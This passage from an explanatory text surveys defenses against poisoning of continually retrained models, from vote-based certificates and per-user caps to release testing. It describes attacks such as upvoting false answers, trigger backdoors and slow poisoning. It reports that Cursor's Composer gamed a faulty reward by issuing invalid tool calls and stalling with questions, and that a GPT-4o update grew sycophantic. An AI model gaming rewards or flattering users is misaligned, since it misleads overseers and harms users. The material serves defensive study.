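When only two categories receive votes, the correct one always needs 13 of the 24 to win. As the attack reaches further back, fewer classifiers can supply those 13 votes.

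| Months since the attack began | Unaffected classifiers | Share that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| 5 | 19 | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| 8 | 16 | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| 11 | 13 | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| 12 | 12 | All 12, and only if the tie rule helps |
| 13 | 11 | Impossible |

With more than two categories, the vote can tolerate more disagreement among the older classifiers, because their dissenting votes may be split among several categories. But no vote can certify an answer against an attack that reaches back more than half the window. The older classifiers have at most k − τ votes and the attacker has τ, so once τ is larger than k/2, the attacker wins even if every older classifier agrees.

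A guarantee for duration works similarly, except that the poisoned months may lie anywhere in the window. For every run of d consecutive months, the classifiers outside that run must favor y by more than d votes. This condition is harder to meet than the one for earliness, where the operator has to consider only the latest months.

A plain eight-month quarantine would be simpler because it needs only one classifier, and it would protect every headline against an attack that began within the last eight months. But that classifier would be trained on no news from those eight months, and poison would enter it in full once they had passed. Under temporal aggregation, recent classifiers still vote and can decide the result when the older ones disagree, so the operator gets more current answers but can't be certain that those headlines are protected.

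### The HuffPost test

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months. They simulated a service that keeps collecting headlines and regularly deploys an updated classifier. The baseline accuracy was 54.09%.

For a sizable share of the test headlines, temporal aggregation guaranteed that an attack begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or one lasting up to 6 to 9 months, could not change the answer. These periods are much longer than the day that was enough to catch most Wikipedia vandalism, and the guarantee didn't depend on anyone noticing the attack. The guaranteed answer can still be wrong, because the older classifiers may agree on the wrong category.

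Splitting the data leaves each classifier with little to learn from, because an average month contains about 2,700 headlines, or 66 per category. With k = 24, the headlines used to train the classifiers are also about a year old on average, which reduces accuracy in categories where the news changes fast. If a new topic appeared six months ago, at most six of the 24 classifiers were trained on headlines about it, and the rest have to classify such a headline by its other words.

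The system therefore delays the effect of a genuine change in the news much as it delays an attack. It may take 13 months before classifiers trained on data that reflects the change are sure to outvote the others. The operator could shorten the window to adapt faster, but this would weaken the guarantee. A window of 12 months halves the average age of the data, but it can't certify anything against an attack that began seven months ago.

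### An attacker who keeps going

The guarantee holds no matter how many items are poisoned. An attacker who submits a million headlines in one month still controls only one vote, even if the headlines come from a million accounts. Making each headline look harmless doesn't help either, since the method never inspects individual items.

An attacker who poisons the data every month controls a majority of the votes, 13 of 24, after 13 months. On a headline where the honest classifiers disagree, a few months of poisoning may be enough to change the result. Doubling the window to 48 months would raise the time needed for a majority to 25 months, but the average vote would then be based on data two years old.

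The ceiling v/(1 − v) for the centroid detector holds however long the attack lasts, but it is low only while v, the attacker's share of the new data, is small. Temporal aggregation tolerates any share, but only for a limited time. An operator could reasonably use both by limiting each source's share within a month and taking a vote across months.

Temporal aggregation probably resists very gradual poisoning better than its guarantee suggests. The boiling-frog attacks succeeded because each retrained detector accepted more chaff than the last. Separate monthly classifiers do not build on one another in this way, so the attacker has to supply enough poison each month to change that month's classifier. The guarantee does not account for this difficulty and counts a month as lost if it contains a single poisoned headline. If one bad headline a month changes none of the classifiers, the attack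 fails even after ten years, although the guarantee does not cover this case.

The attacker may also watch each release and adjust the next month's poison. Earlier research found that this can be much more effective than preparing all the poison in advance. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) cites that research as the reason for developing certificates for learning from human feedback as it arrives. Wang and Feizi's vote count already covers such an attacker, because it allows for any votes from the poisoned classifiers.

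### Could a language model vote?

The NSA and its partners recommend combining several distinct models, so that a majority can remain accurate when poisoned data affects only some of them. Running 24 copies of a small headline classifier takes little compute, but doing the same with a large language model means running 24 large models to write each answer.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, measured how much running many versions of a model slows its answers. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts, without regard to date, and trained one version of a small, 1-billion-parameter model on each. On a single graphics processor, the time for an answer rose from 0.3 seconds to 150. Running all versions in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but the operator would have to pay for the hardware. At 0.3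 seconds each, 24 monthly versions would take about seven seconds on one processor.

They also tried training only the last three layers, so that the versions could share most of their computation. This made answers about six times as fast but reduced accuracy in choosing the right tool from 67% to 54%. The typical guarantee also weakened. An attacker needed at least 163 poisoned examples to force a different valid tool call, down from 249.

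Choosing a tool is a single decision, like choosing a news category. Free text is much harder to certify because one changed token can alter everything after it, so all the versions must vote on each token before any of them continues to the next. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 versions on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between answers. On average, ordinary voting could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer with one poisoned example, and less than one token with nine. Since the calculation assumes that one bad example corrupts an entire version, the same arithmetic would apply to 20 monthly versions with one or nine poisoned months. Real monthly versions might do worse because they would probably disagree more often.

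Voting worked well against an actual attack far larger than these guarantees cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the preference data, the attack success rate reached 48.9% for single models but never exceeded 5.73% when the 20 versions voted. Voting may therefore still be useful when the guarantees no longer apply.

Training the versions separately also loses what a model could learn from all the data together. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six language models from scratch on web pages from separate two-year periods between 2013 and 2024. Three ways of combining them reached average accuracies of 49.3% to 49.6% on eight general tests, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on all the data. The method was meant to keep a model from using knowledge of the future, not to resist poisoning. The combinations also average the models' probabilities instead of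 counting votes, so one very confident poisoned model could have more influence than it would with a single vote.

Developers have a strong financial reason to avoid training separate models. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark that simulates monthly updates from web crawls, tests whether continuing to train an existing model can match periodic retraining at lower cost. Continuing from last month's checkpoint is convenient, but it also passes the effects of any poisoned data from last month to every later version. Votes from 24 checkpoints in such a sequence would therefore not be independent.

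One way to avoid running several models for every user request is to vote only during training. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a separate model on each data source and have these models jointly write new training answers. They then train a fresh model on those answers, and users interact only with that model. In the simplest version, a token's score before rescaling is the lowest probability that any source model gives it, so a token gets little weight if only one model favors it. In one test, two source models had both learned to end answers with a joke, but each also began with its own odd prefix. The final model kept the label that introduced the joke in 94.1% of 320 answers and never used either prefix.

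An operator could treat each month as a source. The extra work would then be mainly in training, but a patient attacker would still defeat the method. Narang and colleagues tested a rule under which a token needed support from three of four models. As the number of models trained on bad medical advice rose from one to three, the number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 to 13 and then 36. They warn that one actor can pose as several sources. An attacker who contributed every month would appear in every monthly source without needing to pose as anyone else.

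Consensus between months would also remove much of what makes new data useful. Narang and colleagues assume that more sources teach the wanted behavior than teach any unwanted one. But only one monthly model supports a fact that first appeared in the latest month, and the same is true of poison that first appeared then. A rule requiring three months of agreement would keep both out for the first two months and could admit both in the third.

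## Limits on one user's influence in chat models trained on ratings

Temporal aggregation fails against someone who submits poisoned data every month, so the operator also has to limit how much each person can contribute. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) simulated training without such a limit and found that one ordinary user could change a chat model's behavior for everyone using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes.

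Developers, including OpenAI, have trained models on user votes. They had some reason to think this was safe, because honest voters far outnumber any one attacker and people can vote only on text the model wrote. The restriction to model-written text turned out to be weak, because an attacker can prompt the model to pick at random between a true and a false statement, then upvote the response when it picks the false one.

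### What one user's votes did

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, using KTO, a method that makes upvoted responses more probable and downvoted ones less probable. For the honest votes, they used examples from a public dataset that Zephyr had already been trained on, so these votes should have changed the model little.

In the first test, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 votes and tried to teach the model about the "wag", an invented animal. The researchers then measured how often the model rated the false answer to a multiple-choice question as more probable than the ordinary one. This rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% in a stronger version of the attack. An attacker who could write the model's responses directly reached 97%.

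A second test used fake financial news, with 240 training runs for each combination of hostile and honest votes. When the attacker cast 1,000 votes and honest users cast 2,000, the share of false answers rose from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 honest votes, it rose from 32% to 73%. The extra honest votes cut the attacker's share of the data from 33% to 9% but lowered the final rate of false answers by only 12 percentage points. In a third test, 2,000 hostile votes out of 5,000 made the model prefer code with a security flaw 53% of the time, up from 3% or less. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a routine check of the model's abilities before release would have missed these changes.

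The effects were weaker in some other conditions. The false facts rarely appeared when the model answered in its own words. The figure for invented facts was 11% with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers, compared with 51% to 65% with KTO. All the votes were simulated, and nobody tried the attack on a live service.

Hilel and colleagues tested no defenses. They urge developers to be careful with unfiltered votes and note that commercial providers may already have private filters that would stop the attack. All the hostile votes in their scenario come from one user, so capping each user's influence is an obvious defense to try.

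### Caps on ratings, weight and gradients

The simplest cap keeps at most a fixed number of ratings from each account. Suppose 1,000,000 honest users give two ratings each. To supply 1% of the data, an attacker needs x ratings, where

x / (2,000,000 + x) = 0.01,

so x is about 20,200. Without a cap, one account could submit them all. With a cap of 10 ratings, the attacker needs about 2,020 accounts.

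The table also shows how many accounts it takes to submit 250 ratings. Hilel and colleagues saw strong effects with about that many ratings, although their datasets were at least 200 times smaller than this one.

| Ratings kept per account | Accounts needed for 1% of the data | Accounts needed for 250 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 404 | 5 |
| 10 | 2,020 | 25 |
| 2 | 10,100 | 125 |

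A low cap discards no honest ratings here because every honest user gives exactly two. Real users vary more in how many ratings they give. Suppose 20,000 enthusiasts give 50 ratings each, which is half of the total, and nobody else gives more than 10. A cap of 10 then discards 800,000 honest ratings and leaves 1,200,000. The attacker now needs only about 1,210 accounts for a 1% share, because there are fewer honest ratings to dilute the poisoned ones.

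The operator could keep every rating and limit each account's total weight instead. If an account's ratings together count as one, each rating from a user who submits 50 counts as 1/50. The attacker's share of the total weight then equals their share of the accounts, so they need about 10,100 accounts to get 1% of the weight. But a pharmacist who carefully rates 50 medical answers has no more influence than someone who rates one answer.

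Neither rule allows for the fact that some ratings change the weights much more than others, just as a few well-timed bursts of traffic could dominate the PCA detector. Per-user gradient clipping limits the change itself. A gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment that training would make in response to some data. At each training step, the operator adds up the gradients from one user's ratings to get a vector g, and replaces it with

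g × min(1, C/‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and C is the cap. Short vectors stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C. If the step averages over 1,000 users, no user contributes more than C/1,000 to the average.

Clipping helps less against a group because its members can all push the weights in the same direction, while honest users push in many directions and much of their effect cancels out. If 25 of the 1,000 users push at full strength in a direction that the other 975 hardly touch, those 25 determine how the model changes in that direction. Poisoned data got past the size filter in Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's example with 10,000 features for much the same reason.

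### Influence that raters have to earn

A fixed cap on each user's influence is the same for a day-old account as for one with years of reliable ratings. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a cap that rises as a rater builds a record of reliable ratings. Resnick and Sami designed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much someone will like a film or a book.

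The influence limiter is an algorithm that records how each rating changed the prediction for a particular person. When that person later rates the same film, the algorithm checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Raters gain credit for improvements and lose it for damage. The algorithm scales down each new rating's influence so that it can do no more harm than the rater's credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n. Over its lifetime, an account can therefore do at most c/n of net damage, and an attacker with n accounts can do at most c. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many of the other raters are honest.

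Limiting new raters' influence also means the system learns less from honest newcomers. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, a new rater starts with an allowance of 0.001. If each accurate rating doubled the allowance, it would reach 1 after ten ratings. Preparing for a million fake accounts instead of 1,000 would add only about ten more ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c, and this doubling is roughly why. They also proved that no other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

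Limiting one user's influence is harder in chat models than in recommenders. A film recommender can update a rater's credit after the person it made the prediction for watches the film, but a chat service usually gets no later judgment of the same answer. An operator could have trusted reviewers rate a sample of answers and give users credit for agreeing with them, but the operator would learn little about subjects that the reviewers never see.

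The guarantee also concerns net damage, so an attacker may build up credit with accurate ratings and then use it to submit false ones. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, where the good and the harm are of the same kind. But accurate ratings of a thousand recipes would hardly make up for teaching a model to write insecure banking software. Resnick and Sami's measure also leaves out a rating's indirect effects on later predictions, which may matter more when a model keeps learning from ratings of its own answers.

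### What a new account costs

A reputation system still has to limit the number of fake accounts. Resnick and Sami proved that a system that must withstand unlimited fake accounts has to ignore honest raters too, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from someone guessing at random.

A cap per account therefore protects the model only if additional accounts are expensive. If accounts cost 10 cents each, the 2,020 accounts in the example cost $202, and the 25 accounts needed for 250 ratings cost $2.50. If the operator counts ratings only from subscribers who pay $20 a month, the same attacks cost $40,400 and $500. (These prices are only for illustration.) Making accounts 200 times as expensive raises the attacker's costs as much as making the cap 200 times as strict, but lowering a cap of 10 ratings to 1 makes it only 10 times as strict. The drawback of counting only subscribers'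 ratings is that the operator learns nothing from people who use the free version, who may want different things from the model.

Requiring a minimum account age burdens honest users less and stops attackers who are in a hurry. An attacker can get around it by opening accounts a year in advance and leaving them idle or using them for ordinary questions.

Attackers can also pay real people for ratings. Resnick and Sami mention a side market where people could buy votes for their articles on the news site Digg. Bought votes come from real accounts with real histories, so phone verification and account-age limits don't stop them. The cost of an attack then depends on how much users charge for their ratings.

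### Differential privacy as a formal cap

Differential privacy started as a way to protect personal data. A training method that adds randomness is differentially private if the resulting model would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) used the same property to limit poisoning, since a person whose data hardly affect the model can't do much to corrupt it.

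In its user-level form, the definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in the data from one user. For every possible outcome S of training,

P(S when training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(S when training on D′).

S can be any property of the finished model, such as "recommends the obscure library for most database questions". A smaller ε means a stricter cap. Developers usually enforce the cap by clipping each user's gradient and adding enough random noise to hide any one user's contribution.

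If k users collude, replacing their data one user at a time changes the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε at each step, and so by at most e^(kε) in total. With ε = 0.1, ten users can make an outcome at most e^1, or 2.7, times as likely, and 100 users at most e^10, or about 22,000 times. If the model would have recommended the library with a probability of one in a million, ten users can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million, while 100 users might raise it to 2.2%. At about 139 users, the upper bound passes 100% and no longer limits their influence.

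These numbers don't depend on how many honest users there are, so ten attackers face the same limit in a service with a thousand users as in one with a billion. An operator worried about a small, fixed number of hostile accounts may find this kind of limit more useful than one on the attacker's share of the data.

Ma and colleagues proved their theorem for individual data items, and the user-level version follows if everything from one user counts as one item. They also built attacks on two standard kinds of private learner. The attacks worked when the attacker could alter enough items, but they were weaker than the theorem allows. Private learners may therefore be safer in practice than the theorem guarantees, or stronger attacks may exist.

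Repeated training weakens the guarantee for a learning loop because the ε values of the updates add up. If ε is 0.1 for each monthly update, the total can reach 1.2 for a user who contributes all year. Ten such users can then change a probability by a factor of up to e^12, or about 163,000, compared with 2.7 after one update. To prevent this, the operator has to set one ε for the whole period and either add more noise to each update or stop learning from an account once it reaches that limit.

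Many practical methods satisfy only a looser definition, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. This extra term also grows along the same chain of replacements. With δ at one in a million, ε = 0.1 and 100 colluding users, it reaches about 0.21, so an outcome that was impossible on clean data might have a 21% chance.

The cap also limits users who are right. If only ten pharmacists notice that the model gives dangerous advice about a rare drug, their corrections can make the right answer at most 2.7 times as likely. The operator could send such corrections to a human reviewer instead of relying on training to correct the model.

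### An attacker who watches the model

Differential privacy's guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, which makes it pessimistic. Bose and colleagues instead calculate how much damage an attacker who controls a fixed share of the incoming data can do to a particular learner. They assume the attacker knows the model's exact state after every update and uses it to choose the next poisoned data.

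In this contamination model, as in Kloft and Laskov's, each new data point comes from the attacker with probability v. The attacker may choose any point in a permitted set, such as the set of points small enough to pass an outlier filter. The learner then moves from its current state θ to a new state θ′. A function ℓ(θ) measures the damage in each state, and the certificate gives an upper bound on the long-run average of ℓ.

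To get a certificate, choose any function λ of the model's state and find the largest value, B, that

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

can take for any state and any permitted choice of poison. E stands for the expected value. The average damage can't exceed B, whatever the attacker does. To see why, note that the damage at each step is at most B + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]. When these limits are added up over many steps, each λ cancels against the next, leaving only the first and the last. Divided by the number of steps, that remainder shrinks to nothing as long as λ stays bounded. One can think of λ as damage that the attacker has prepared but not yet done, so giving up some damage now in order to do more later doesn't get around the limit.

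A running average is a simple example. Suppose the honest data average zero, the attacker can send any number up to 1, and each new number z moves the average from θ to (1 − η)θ + ηz, where η is a small step size. If the damage is θ itself and λ(θ) = θ/η, everything in the expression cancels except the expected value of z, which is at most v. An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore shift the average by at most 0.05 in the long run, however they adapt. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling for the same share was slightly higher, at 0.053 radii, because their attacker's permitted range moves with the detector.

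Any bounded λ gives a valid certificate, but a badly chosen one gives a limit too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues found efficient ways to choose λ for averages and for linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of features. They tested the classifiers on pairs of similar images, such as handwritten ones and sevens, with 1% to 5% poison. The damage from the attacks they tried always stayed below the certified limit.

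They also applied the method to HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings of chat answers. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and trained a reward model to predict the rating from a weighted sum of these numbers. (Developers use reward models to score a chat model's answers during training.) For both helpfulness and correctness, the reward model was vulnerable to adaptive attacks when two settings were poorly chosen: how far each example moves the weights, and how strongly training pulls the weights back toward zero. Better settings lowered the certified damage. An operator could use the certificates to choose these settings before training on ratings from strangers.

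This is still far from a guarantee for a chat model. BERT stays fixed, so the ratings train only the final weighted sum, and the certificate doesn't cover a chat model trained with the resulting rewards. The theorem holds for any learner, but Bose and colleagues leave efficient calculations for deep networks to future work. Like Kloft and Laskov's detector, the method doesn't enforce v.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

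Results from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, raise a serious objection to limiting an attacker's share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports experiments that planted a backdoor, a behavior (here, producing gibberish) that occurs only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. In models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not.

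Those 250 documents poisoned the largest model even though they made up 0.00016% of its training text. That is about a ninth of the share that failed to poison the smallest model, where 100 documents made up about 0.0014%. An operator who had tested only the small model might have wrongly concluded that 0.0014% was a safe share.

The theorems about averages still hold, because they apply only when honest data pull the model back. Clean documents without the trigger phrase probably teach the model little about how to respond to it. The attacker supplies nearly all the data relevant to inputs with the trigger, even if those data are a tiny share of the whole. Likewise, if honest users have submitted only 300 ratings of answers about a database library, an attacker with 25 accounts that submit 10 ratings each supplies about 45% of the ratings on that subject.

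So a low overall share of hostile ratings is not evidence that feedback data are safe. In the example with 2,000,000 honest ratings, 250 hostile ones are about 0.01% of the data. The same paper also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

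The pretraining experiments don't show that 250 votes would plant a backdoor in a commercial chat model. The attacker in those experiments wrote every poisoned document, averaging 1,680 tokens each, whereas a vote adds one bit of information about text the model wrote. Training a model to produce gibberish may also be easier than training it to produce a convincing lie. The researchers didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and in a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Hilel and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred votes can matter among thousands, but they didn't test whether that many would matter among millions.

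Much of an attacker's poisoned text also never reaches the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who tries to comment on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into the final training set. Most pages have no comment section, and filters discard most of the rest. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. They also found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after learning to follow instructions. A model with 709 million weights kept under 15% of the effect, compared with about 40% for one with 65 million.

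An operator can deliberately cause similar losses by training on a random sample of the ratings. If the service uses 1% of its 2,000,000 ratings, an attacker who wants 250 in the sample has to submit about 25,000, which takes 2,500 accounts if each is capped at 10 ratings. Sampling leaves the attacker's share unchanged but cuts the number of poisoned items a hundredfold, and the success of a backdoor seems to depend on the number. The operator also loses 99% of the honest ratings, which may be acceptable for common questions but very harmful for rare ones.

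### Traits that no reader would notice

Training data can also carry traits that no reader would notice, an effect known as subliminal learning. For example, a model may come to prefer dogs after training on lists of numbers written by another model that prefers dogs. Votes can carry such traits too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a biased model chose between number lists written by an unbiased model. Training the unbiased model on those choices alone shifted its favorite animal, though only modestly. The biased model had access to exact probabilities, so it is less clear what human voters could pass on.

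Filtering by content doesn't reliably help. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on paraphrases raised a preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The paper suggests that tracking where data came from, together with testing the model that produced it, may still work.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to find the data responsible for a learned preference by estimating how much each training example contributed to it. For one model that had learned to prefer dogs, the 30% of examples with the highest scores were enough to reproduce the whole effect, and training on only the lowest-scoring examples removed it. The method worked less well for elephants, and on another model, ranking whole examples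 had almost no effect except for dogs. Blocking the model from learning individual tokens generally worked better than removing whole examples. All of these methods start from questions about a known preference, so an operator can't use them without knowing which trait an attacker has planted.

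## Testing and withdrawing model versions at Cursor and OpenAI

A developer can keep the effects of poisoned data from users without recognizing the data itself. They can train on whatever the earlier gates let through, test the resulting model and release it only if it behaves well. Such a test measures the combined effect of many items that may each look harmless. But the test can reveal a problem only if it covers the behavior that changed and the change is large enough to stand out from chance variation.

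### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer model edits code and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrains it on live use as often as every five hours. The method is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high score, called a reward.

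Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's work. Training then adjusts the weights. Before release, Cursor runs the new version through several test suites to check for significant regressions. One suite, CursorBench, contains real requests from the company's own staff with hand-curated solutions, according to Cursor's *Composer*.

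The cycle is short partly because Cursor wants to train each version on data that the same version produced. Older data come from a model that behaved differently. Jackson and colleagues say that training on such data is harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. This conflicts with quarantine, because holding data for 24 hours would mean training on sessions from a model about five versions behind.

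Cursor also runs A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the waiting time) fell by 10.3%. They don't report how many users took part or how much these figures vary by chance.

The improvements are plausible, but such averages would be a poor way to detect poisoned data. If Composer began recommending an insecure library and users accepted it without noticing, those edits would stay in the code and count as successes.

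### What Composer learned from a faulty reward

Cursor found two faults in its reward after Composer had learned to exploit them. One involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, because it then never received a low reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures. Even a filter that discards only useless examples can therefore teach a model unwanted behavior.

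The other fault was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking a question is often the right response, so a reviewer reading one session might have seen nothing wrong. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less over many sessions, and changed the reward.

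Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and object when the model fails. That seems right for failures that users notice, but an attacker can aim for an effect that users won't notice.

Jackson and colleagues describe tests before release, A/B tests and monitoring, but they don't mention provenance records, quarantine, limits on each user's influence, outlier filters or rollback. Cursor may well use some or all of these, because the post is about a training method and companies often keep their defenses against abuse private. Jackson and colleagues also write that Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organizations. Limits on each user's influence would matter more for those versions, because one employee could supply a large share of the data.

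Newer announcements have not filled these gaps. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* presented a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Cursor planned to keep offering Composer 2.5 but did not mention the five-hour updates. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. By the end of November, the product had become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

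According to the July announcement, Cursor left CursorBench, one of the release tests, out of the published results because an old copy of the company's code had accidentally entered the training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size. Test material could also enter the training data in a learning loop if staff use the live model on the tasks from which the company builds its tests. The model would then score well on those tasks even if it had become worse at others.

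### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how a bad model can pass every formal test. The company updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, and in much more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. (Sycophancy is the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.)

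The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

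A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the existing rewards favor an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.25 points, and each of three changes moves the comparison 0.1 points toward flattery. After any one change, the honest answer still wins by 0.15. After all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.05, and training starts to make flattery more common. (OpenAI described its own explanation as an early assessment and did not publish experiments that separate the effects of the changes.)

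OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Expert testers, who talk with each model before launch, did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

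The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on the test. A release test provides independent evidence only if it measures something that the training did not reward.

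Ratings that users gave in the normal way, with no attacker involved, probably helped produce the model that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025. A filter would have had no reason to reject a thumbs-up for a kind answer. An attacker who wanted a similar shift could submit equally ordinary ratings, so inspecting them one at a time would not help in that case either.

Afterward, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models before launch, and base feedback more on long-term satisfaction. The commitment to block launches would have mattered most in this case, since the testers' doubts were the only warning before release.

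### Small steps between versions

Cursor and OpenAI both test whether a new model version is worse than the one it replaces. This comparison works well against a sudden change, but it cannot detect a decline smaller than the test's random error.

Suppose a suite contains 1,000 coding tasks and a model solves 80% of them. If two equally good versions each attempt a fresh random set of 1,000 tasks, their scores will often differ by a point or two. The standard error of the difference is

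√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 percentage points,

so an operator who wants few false alarms has to tolerate a drop of about 3.5 points. Now suppose that poison lowers the true score by 0.1 points with each five-hour release. No comparison between neighboring versions is likely to show anything, yet after 30 days and 144 releases the model has lost 14.4 points. Detecting a 0.1-point drop reliably would take about 2.5 million tasks per version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise, but rarely by enough to close a gap that large.

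If the operator compares each release with a version from the start of the month, the declines between releases add up, as with a fixed reference in drift detection. The true decline from that version reaches 3.5 points after 35 releases, or about a week. The alarm then has a roughly even chance of going off at each test, and that chance rises with every further release.

The reference version has to predate the poisoned data, and the operator has to compare separate skills as well as the overall score. The overall score can hide damage because a learning loop is supposed to raise it. If clean data raise the score by 0.2 points per release while poisoned data make one kind of code less secure, the new model still looks better than the reference. A safer rule is to score each behavior that matters and compare it with the best score any trusted version has achieved.

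### Effects that broad tests miss

Even a fixed reference doesn't help if the tests don't cover the affected behavior. Suppose a suite consists of 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary traffic, and the poison affects a subject that comes up once in 100,000 prompts. The suite has about a 90% chance of containing no prompt on that subject. If it does contain one, a wrong answer changes the score by only 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor is even harder to find, because ordinary test prompts don't contain its trigger. The hostile votes in Hilel and colleagues' experiments likewise barely changed general knowledge scores.

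The developer can't test every subject but can list the actions that would do the most harm. For a coding model, these might include adding a software package, handling passwords and switching off a security check. A few hundred tests of each would reveal a general shift toward insecure code, although an effect limited to one customer's project could still go undetected.

Poison can also build up while a monitored score stays normal. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) simulated this with a small image classifier and an attacker who could see the model's state throughout training. Accuracy stayed within its usual range for 1,000 updates, ending at 82.09%. One more update, on a clean batch of data, cut it to 27.66%, because the earlier updates had changed the weights to make training on that batch harmful.

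That test used federated learning, in which many devices compute updates and send those instead of their data, and the attacker had the unusual power to tamper with the updates directly. When the attacker could alter only the images, the final drop in accuracy was about 12 percentage points if it altered all of them and about 6 if it altered a tenth. Limiting the size of each update also helped. Under a much stricter limit, the final accuracy in the federated test was 80.98%, but such limits also slow down learning from honest updates.

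A developer who tests every version before release would easily notice a fall to 28% and would not release that version. They might then restore the previous version because it scores 82%. This would be dangerous, since that version's weights already contain the 1,000 prepared updates.

### Choosing a checkpoint

OpenAI could easily choose which checkpoint to restore because the bad behavior arrived with one update, users noticed it within days, and the company had long experience with the previous version. Slow poisoning may go undetected for weeks or months, which makes the latest good checkpoint much harder to identify.

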